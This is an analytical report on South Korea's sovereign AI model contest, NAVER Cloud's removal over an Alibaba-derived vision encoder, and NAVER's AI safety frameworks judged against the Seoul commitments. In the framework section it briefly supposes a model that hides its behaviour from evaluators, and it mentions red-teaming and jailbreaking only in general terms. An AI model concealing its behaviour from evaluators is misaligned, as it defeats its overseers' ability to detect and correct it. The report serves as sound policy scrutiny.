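On 15 January the ministry announced that LG AI Research had come first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams. LG earned 33.6 of the 40 points for benchmarks, 31.6 of the 35 from the experts and all 25 from the users, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The ministry eliminated NC AI because of its low score. NAVER Cloud had scored well enough to continue, but the ministry removed it for lack of independence and did not publish its score. Ha Jung-woo, a former NAVER Cloud executive, was the president's senior secretary for AI at the time.

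In its call for entries, the ministry had asked for a domestic model whose developer did everything from design to pre-training, and had ruled out models made by fine-tuning a foreign one. When it announced the results, it said it had judged independence in three ways. The technical test allowed a team to borrow open-source designs but required it, at minimum, to reset the weights and train them itself. The policy test was whether the country could keep developing and running the model without outside interference. The ethical test covered licences and credit to other people's work. Upstage and SK Telecom were criticised for missing references, but the experts considered that a lesser fault.

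Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung gave two explanations of what NAVER Cloud had done wrong, according to a briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He first said that the team building a sovereign model must initialise the model's weights and then train them itself. He later said that external encoders are common, and that the problem was NAVER's use of the weights "in a frozen state", without updating them.

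The second explanation is wrong about the vision encoder. NAVER's team wrote that it kept training this encoder throughout, and the similarity figure supports this, since a frozen copy would score 100%. At 99.51%, if the two lists are about equally long, the difference between them is about a tenth of their length. Ryu's description matches the audio encoder in 8B Omni. The mistake doesn't affect his first explanation, because the vision encoder still began with Alibaba's weights. Under the second explanation, NAVER Cloud had a reasonable case that it had done what the ministry wanted.

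### NAVER's defence, and whether the rule was clear

NAVER Cloud said the language model, which does the reasoning, was entirely its own. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and argued that large AI companies routinely reuse such standard parts. It also said it already had an encoder, VUClip, and could replace Alibaba's at any time.

The encoder was indeed a small part of the model, perhaps 2% of its weights. But NAVER Cloud had promoted 32B Think for solving exam questions from photographs, which the model couldn't do without an encoder. And if VUClip was ready to replace that encoder, the company took a strange risk by leaving VUClip out of its entry in a contest about independence.

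Some critics' worry that Alibaba could change or withdraw its licence seems a weak objection, because the ministry accepted that the licence allowed NAVER's use, and NAVER already had a copy of the weights. The better argument is that the government was funding teams able to train a complete model, and a team that starts from someone else's encoder has not demonstrated that ability for images. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University told DigitalToday that the decision was predictable given the purpose of the contest. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University disagreed with the emphasis on training from scratch, saying that what matters is having the rights and control needed to change and run the model.

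It is less clear whether NAVER Cloud should have known the rule. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), the ministry says that its guidelines included examples, that it explained the concept at briefings, and that NAVER Cloud never asked about encoders. But Lee reports that the detailed guidelines dealt mainly with the body of the model and left room for interpretation about encoders and tokenizers. Kan and colleagues write that the government extended the rule to auxiliary parts only after the teams had submitted their models.

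The wording of the call supports both sides. The encoder alone is a fine-tuned foreign model, which the call excluded, but the complete system is not, because NAVER trained the language model from random weights. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that the ministry then promised more detailed guidelines and said it was considering points for how much of the training a team did itself. The promise of more detailed guidelines suggests that the original rule was unclear.

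On balance, the principle was clear enough that a careful team would have asked about it, but how it applied to an encoder was too unclear to justify automatic removal without hearing from the team first. NAVER Cloud sent an explanation after the controversy began, but the ministry disregarded it because the evaluation was already under way or, in another account of the same briefing, already over.

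### The empty place and the second round

The ministry had planned to keep four teams and now had three, so it opened a place to any capable company, including the two it had just removed. NAVER Cloud said it respected the decision and was not considering another attempt, DigitalToday reported the same day. NC AI and Kakao also declined. The place went to Motif Technologies, founded in February 2025.

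In the second round, in August 2026, the ministry eliminated Motif. It later published the scores at Motif's request and with the other teams' consent. They appear in Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, with the maximum for each part in brackets here:

| Part of the evaluation | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
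| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| State agency's tests (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| AI professionals (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Members of the public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Without the two user tests, Motif would have finished second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have been last. The users knew which company had built each model, and Motif complained that this favoured famous names. The complaint is fair, but Motif's websites may also have been worse to use, which a benchmark would not measure. Kan and colleagues were puzzled to hear that the experts feared Motif's technology could leave the country through foreign investors, since the contest requires every team to publish its technology anyway.

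The experts also checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence. The government plans to raise the remaining teams' allocation of NVIDIA B200 processors from 768, the number Motif had to itself, to about 1,000, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation*. But the ministry was already reconsidering the contest's structure because models abroad were advancing so quickly, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

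### NAVER Cloud after the contest

NAVER Cloud replaced the disputed part, at least in a small model. Sung Nako said in April 2026 that the company had developed its own vision encoder, and NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) gave the details in June. The encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, has about 637 million weights, which started from random values. It learned to match images with Korean and English captions over some 30 billion samples. The team then trained it together with a temporary language model, which they later discarded, so that the encoder would learn to pick up small print and other detail. The team also trained an audio encoder on about 1,000 hours of speech.

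The team put both encoders into SEED 4B, which beat 8B Omni on every test NAVER reported despite being half the size. The largest gains were in visual mathematics and probably came more from new reasoning training than from the encoder. Reading documents is a better test of the encoder. SEED 4B scored 92.9 on DocVQA, 3.7 points above 8B Omni and slightly below the 95.0 scored by Alibaba's similarly sized model. So NAVER Cloud could build a competitive vision encoder, as it had claimed, though it published this one five months after its removal from the contest.

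The removal did little harm to NAVER Cloud's other government business. At a seminar in April, the company presented its work on a shared AI platform for central and local government. According to DigitalToday, the models newly available on the platform included a HyperCLOVA X reasoning model with 32 billion weights. This was presumably 32B Think, the model that the science ministry had found insufficiently independent.

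In June NAVER Cloud joined the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that develops open models with NVIDIA. NAVER (2026) argued that this strengthened sovereign AI, because it would still train HyperCLOVA X from scratch on its own data, own the result and contribute only source code to the coalition. But an anonymous industry source told ZDNet Korea that NAVER was ultimately NVIDIA's customer and that its ability to develop models could weaken. The source added that if NAVER used NVIDIA's models in training, the two companies would have to settle who owned the resulting weights.

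The arrangement would probably meet the technical minimum that 32B Think failed, since NAVER would start from random weights. But borrowing training data and methods for the main language model could make NAVER more dependent than borrowing an encoder, which it replaced within months. The ministry also wanted teams to gather their own data, so the outcome would depend on how strictly it held them to that aim.

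The two companies also plan to build what NVIDIA calls AI factories, data centres designed for AI. They would start with 55 megawatts at NAVER's Sejong site in 2027, then expand to 200 megawatts by 2028 and eventually to a gigawatt, according to Tech Times' *Naver, Nvidia Seal 1GW AI Factory Plan* (2026). The alliance covers finding customers abroad as well as supplying chips.

NAVER Cloud also made defence a priority. It set up a dedicated unit in June, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 네이버클라우드, 국방 AI 본게임 채비…AIDC·FDE 카드 꺼냈다*, and then sent engineers to work on military systems. At a seminar on 18 September, it proposed training "semi-finished" models on public and unclassified military data. Its engineers would then take the models into the closed military network and finish training them there on classified data. Sung showed a simulation in which AI steered a drone, and said tests on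 real aircraft were going well. He did not say which aircraft or who was running the tests, according to iNews24.

On 3 September, the science ministry chose NAVER Cloud's consortium to build a cybersecurity model, the company's largest project since the contest. It beat a consortium led by SK Telecom, which had just come first in the main contest. The winning consortium has 32 members, including LG CNS and LG Uplus, and will receive up to 256 B200 processors for ten months, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). LG AI Research is also a member, and the partners have 830 terabytes of security data, according to 장 (2026), in *[종합] 네이버, '보안 AI' 품었다…GPU·데이터·실증 역량 앞세워*. The ministry also describes this model as sovereign, so NAVER Cloud is again developing a sovereign model with public money, this time with LG AI Research,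 the winner of the January round, as a partner.

### Sovereignty as the power to decide

Bae Seong-jun, a NAVER Cloud executive, has defined sovereign AI as the ability to build, run and change the system through domestic decisions. On 6 October 2026 he rejected the choice between building everything alone and depending on others. He divided AI infrastructure into chips and power, data centres, cloud services, and models with the services built on them. He also said that good open-weight models have made it easier to use foreign models, iNews24 reports.

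By this definition, 32B Think was sovereign even with Alibaba's encoder. NAVER Cloud held the weights, had already altered them through training, and could run the model in its own data centres without asking Alibaba. The ministry's policy test was similar, and NAVER Cloud might well have passed it. It failed the technical minimum, which concerned where the weights came from. A model can meet that minimum and still fail Bae's test, for instance if a Korean team trains it from scratch but runs it on a foreign cloud whose owner can switch it off.

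Bae's definition protects against a supplier interfering with a system already in use. The ministry's rule prepares for a time when foreign companies stop publishing good models, which Kan and colleagues consider a real possibility. If that happened, a country that only knew how to operate such models could keep the old ones but would fall behind. The ministry's rule makes more sense for a contest meant to develop the skill of building models, even though the ministry applied it badly. Bae's definition is more useful to a hospital or ministry choosing a system to buy.

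NAVER has not held to Bae's view consistently. When it presented SEED 4B to military buyers in June, NAVER wrote that they could adopt a model with confidence only if it relied entirely on the developer's own technology.

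## NAVER's AI safety framework, from 2024 to 2026

NAVER has published two AI safety frameworks. The first, which NAVER now calls ASF Beta, came out in June 2024 and covered the risks of people losing control of AI systems and of people misusing them. The second, ASF 2.0, came out in July 2026. It deals with the safety of NAVER's services and has no category for loss of control.

### The promises made in Seoul

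On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, among them NAVER, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France in early 2025, according to a UK government press release.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give examples. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each company would also describe how it keeps risks below the thresholds, including how it secures unreleased weights, and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy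 the model at all.

The companies also promised to assign responsibility for this work, report publicly on how they carry it out, and explain what part outsiders play. A company that changes its approach should say so publicly and give its reasons.

All of this applies only to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. HyperCLOVA X probably falls short of that definition now, since 32B Think was already far behind the leading models when it came out. But NAVER (2024) described HyperCLOVA X as a frontier model in August 2024, so it can't easily argue that the promises never covered its work.

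### ASF Beta

NAVER published ASF Beta on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul announcement and well before the deadline. In the English version, NAVER (2024) defines loss-of-control risk as the risk that AI systems cause "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse risk as the risk that people use AI to develop biochemical weapons or use it against its original purpose.

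In the Korean version, NAVER (2024) adds that loss-of-control risk does not rise continuously as AI performance improves, although some people think it could appear once systems become advanced enough. NAVER says it monitors this risk because society is worried. In the English version, which has no such sentence, NAVER says it takes the risk seriously.

In ASF Beta, NAVER sorts AI systems into three levels for loss of control. "Hyperscale AI" has no evaluation schedule. "Frontier AI", the most capable systems that exist now or will soon, is evaluated every three months, or earlier if performance has risen sixfold. NAVER will decide later what to do about "future AI". Its August 2024 article called HyperCLOVA X both hyperscale and frontier.

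For misuse, NAVER uses a two-by-two matrix. One side is the system's purpose and the other is how much it needs safety guardrails.

| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until further safety measures reduce the risk |
| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

The framework's English text gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example of a special purpose. Read literally, this would allow NAVER to supply a bioweapons system to authorised users if it judged the need for guardrails to be low. The Korean example is the development of biochemical substances, which could include ordinary work at a drug company. NAVER's English press release also uses the milder wording, so "weaponization" is probably a poor translation.

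NAVER gives no criteria for deciding whether the need for guardrails is high or low. That judgement determines whether a system gets a restricted release or none, so two teams could reach opposite decisions about the same system. The matrix also depends on NAVER controlling who uses a system, but NAVER can't monitor a copy of an open SEED model running on someone else's computer or restrict it to authorised users. NAVER's August 2024 article had listed the open release of frontier capabilities as a danger for this reason, though the first SEED models were small.

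The Future AI Center, which NAVER opened in January 2024, brings together staff from different departments to discuss risks. A risk management working group then chooses which risks to take to the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. NAVER doesn't mention NAVER Cloud or NAVER Cloud's separate board in either framework, so it is unclear what Kim Yu-won could decide alone and what he would have to refer upwards.

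### What the sixfold rule decides

NAVER suggests measuring performance by the amount of computing used in training. Some substitute for test scores is necessary because a model that already scores 50 out of 100 cannot improve its score sixfold.

As an illustration, suppose that NAVER had last evaluated 32B Think and then trained its planned model with 500 billion weights on the same amount of text. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, *D*. The new model would need

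(500 billion × *D*) / (32 billion × *D*) ≈ 15.6

times as much compute. This is more than six, so NAVER would have to evaluate the model immediately instead of waiting for the next quarterly review. On the same text, any dense model with more than 192 billion weights would cross the line. So would a model the size of 32B Think if NAVER trained it on more than six times as much text.

If the larger model used only 40 billion of its weights for each token, it would need about 1.25 times the compute of 32B Think. The rule would then not apply, even if the model was much more capable. Better data and training methods can also raise performance without extra compute.

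The quarterly schedule should catch these cases within three months. A more serious problem is that the rule covers only the timing of evaluations. NAVER doesn't specify which tests to run, which results would be alarming, or what must follow from them. If evaluators found a model that hid its behaviour from them, they could report it to the working group and perhaps to the board, but ASF Beta wouldn't require the board to stop the model.

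*FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds as points at which a model's potential risks call for closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. The sixfold rule fits the part about closer inspection. It is not a threshold in the Seoul text's sense, because a model can become six times as powerful without being dangerous, or become dangerous after a much smaller improvement.

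### ASF 2.0

NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* is dated 7 July 2026. Song Dae-seop, who leads AI safety policy at NAVER, presented it at a forum in Seoul the next day. NAVER gives three reasons for the new version. The company is building AI into existing services such as search and shopping. Those services now often combine several models, some from NAVER and some from other companies, whereas in 2024 a single large model typically handled every request. South Korea also has a new AI law.

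The framework starts by classifying risks. NAVER lists three groups to protect (users, members of society, and the "AI service ecosystem") and three values (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). Pairing each group with each value gives nine categories, which NAVER names without giving examples. Some are easy to illustrate, such as a shopping agent harming a user's economic value by buying the wrong thing. But the life and physical safety of a service ecosystem is hard to make sense of, and NAVER mentions only users and the public in its definition of that value.

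A second matrix sets the safety measures for each service. It first separates services in a "special domain" from general ones, then divides the general services by how widely people will use them.

| Service | NAVER's rating | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Assess impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Set suitable safety measures in advance |
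| General domain, broad use | Notable risk | Set suitable safety measures in advance |
| General domain, narrow use | Low risk | Set safety measures, then respond to problems after launch |

The special domain covers areas that use "high-impact AI", as defined in the AI Basic Act. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and sets basic duties on safety, transparency and user protection. Generative AI, high-impact AI and large-scale advanced AI need particular attention, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for companies. NAVER's AI services are largely generative, so the law affects it directly. In ASF 2.0, NAVER also promises to label AI-generated content that people might mistake for real and to give users a way to report problems.

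Borrowing the legal definition gives NAVER's staff a clearer boundary than they had in ASF Beta. It also changes the meaning of "special," which in 2024 referred to purposes that worry society, such as work with biochemical substances. The term now depends on a legal category, so a dangerous use outside that category counts as general.

Service teams apply the framework through a review called CHEC 2.0, short for Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations. The review runs from a service's planning to its evaluation after launch, and extends an ethics consultation that NAVER introduced in 2022. NAVER said it had used CHEC 2.0 at every stage of AI Tab, its AI search service (Lee, 2026, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*).

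Oversight has three layers. The service teams carry out the framework. Above them are the risk management working group and the AI Safety Center, which NAVER set up in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer. The board and its risk management committee make the final decisions. A permanent safety office is an improvement on a discussion group drawn from other departments. NAVER describes the centre as independent, but its job includes helping service teams apply the framework, which could make its staff reluctant to oppose a launch they have worked on. NAVER does not mention an internal audit of the centre's work.

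### A cyber-offence model under both frameworks

NAVER Cloud leads a government-backed project to build a security model. A model that finds flaws in computer networks for defenders can often help attackers break into them.

Under ASF Beta, the model's purpose would almost certainly be classed as special. The matrix does at least bar deployment to anyone if NAVER judges the need for guardrails to be high. A team that wanted to sell the model might argue that careful vetting of customers keeps the need low, which would allow NAVER to offer it to authorised users. That argument is hard to rule out because ASF Beta gives no criteria for judging the need.

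In ASF 2.0, the people at risk would be members of society, who could lose money or, if someone attacked a hospital, their lives. If the service met the legal definition of high-impact AI, NAVER would assess it before launch and keep evaluating it afterwards. Otherwise it would be in the general domain, probably with narrow use because it would have few customers. The matrix rates narrow-use services in the general domain as low risk, but NAVER's accompanying explanation treats any general service with a high expected impact as a notable risk, which would require safety measures in advance.

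None of the ratings leads to a decision not to deploy. NAVER writes that it will use safety evaluations to determine whether a service meets its standards, so it could still refuse to launch one, but it doesn't commit to refusing in any particular case. The number of users is also a poor guide to risk, because a single user could do great damage with a cyber-offence model, although it makes sense to worry more about a search assistant with tens of millions of users than about one with a thousand.

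NAVER Cloud already sells military AI, which poses a similar problem. OECD's *Naver Cloud Unveils Lightweight AI Model for Military Applications in South Korea* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, lists the model, SEED 4B, as a potential risk that has caused no harm so far. NAVER unveiled the model a few weeks before ASF 2.0. Neither framework mentions military use, and NAVER has not explained how it rated the model.

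### The missing loss-of-control rules

NAVER writes that it built the new classification on the misuse risks in ASF Beta, but it does not say what happened to the loss-of-control risk. ASF 2.0 does not include that category, the three-month schedule or the sixfold rule, and none of NAVER's three reasons for the new framework explains why.

NAVER hasn't stated whether the old rules still apply. Its AI safety page presents ASF 2.0 as its framework and mentions ASF Beta only as the source of the misuse risks. But NAVER has kept ASF Beta online, in an edition that lists the AI Safety Center as the document's manager. The centre did not exist before March 2026, so NAVER must have updated the document since then, and it left both rules in. The simplest reading is that ASF 2.0 has replaced them.

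There are good reasons to centre a safety framework on services. The same model can be harmless in a tool that summarises reviews and risky in an agent that spends money. When a service passes a request through several models, the handover can introduce mistakes even if each model is safe alone. NAVER can also limit what a service allows bought-in models to do, even though it can't control how other companies train them. And many of its HyperCLOVA X projects run on small models, which a review of frontier systems would have missed.

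However, some dangers exist before a service does. Someone could steal a model's weights, or download them legally and build a service that NAVER will never review. A capable model could also cause trouble while NAVER's staff are using it internally. NAVER notes in ASF 2.0 that its AI is starting to reason and act on its own within limits that users set. Such systems are still far from disempowering humanity, but their growing autonomy makes it odd that NAVER dropped the only category about losing control.

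NAVER has not argued that its models are well behind the frontier and that other companies will meet this danger first. That would be a reasonable argument, but it would fit poorly with the plan for a model of 500 billion weights. Reviewing services is a sensible addition for a company like NAVER, but NAVER could have added it without giving up the quarterly check on a handful of models, which would have taken little effort to keep.

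### Both versions against the Seoul text

| Seoul commitment | ASF Beta | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before and after deployment | Yes, with a quarterly review of frontier systems | Yes, service by service, with no fixed interval |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No | No |
| Secure unreleased weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Withhold a model if risk stays too high | Yes, for deployment | No explicit promise |
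| Halt development if risk stays too high | No | No |
| Assign responsibility | Yes | Yes, in more detail |
| Give public reasons for changes | – | Partly, but not for dropping loss of control |

ASF Beta only partly met the commitments. ASF 2.0 has better governance but falls further short on severe risks, the commitments' main subject.

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, found similar gaps in the first version. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies on nine elements. NAVER's had five: safeguards for deployment, conditions for halting deployment, a schedule of evaluations, accountability and a plan for updates. It lacked capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, and a commitment to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities. It was also the only one of the twelve policies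 with nothing on protecting model weights. ASF 2.0 fills none of these gaps, and it no longer sets conditions for halting deployment.

Weak safety frameworks are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The study predates ASF 2.0, but one of its warnings applies to the new framework. When companies revise their frameworks without logging the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise.

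### Evidence of practice

NAVER's own schedule required about eight quarterly evaluations of frontier systems between June 2024 and July 2026. The company has published no results from them. It may have carried them out privately, but outsiders cannot check, and even a list of dates and models evaluated would have helped. The Seoul text asks for public transparency unless publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

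NAVER's work on bias and harmful answers is better documented. Its researchers helped build three Korean datasets. SQuARe covers sensitive questions and acceptable answers, KoSBi covers social bias, and KoBBQ adapts an English-language test of bias to Korean society. NAVER used them on HyperCLOVA X and released parts of the research for others to use. Stereotypes differ between countries, so a test translated from English would miss some Korean prejudices and include others that hardly exist in Korea.

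NAVER also has a red team, a group that attacks the company's models to find weaknesses. In August 2024 the company said the team regularly tested 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, factual errors and copyright infringement. The team dates from 2021, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs*. In April 2024 NAVER took part in a public red-teaming event with government agencies and other AI companies. Participants tried to provoke harmful answers in seven areas: human rights violations, disinformation, inconsistency, cyberattacks, bias, illegal content, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. NAVER's description of the event doesn't include how often the attacks succeeded or what the company changed as a result.

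These efforts address problems that users encounter, and the datasets are useful to other developers of Korean models. Apart from the cyberattack category, the efforts have little to do with the severe risks in the Seoul text, since a model could pass every bias test and still help someone make a weapon.

NAVER writes in ASF 2.0 that it regularly shares its safety work through publications such as an "AI Safety Progress Report". No issue of that report appears to be public yet.
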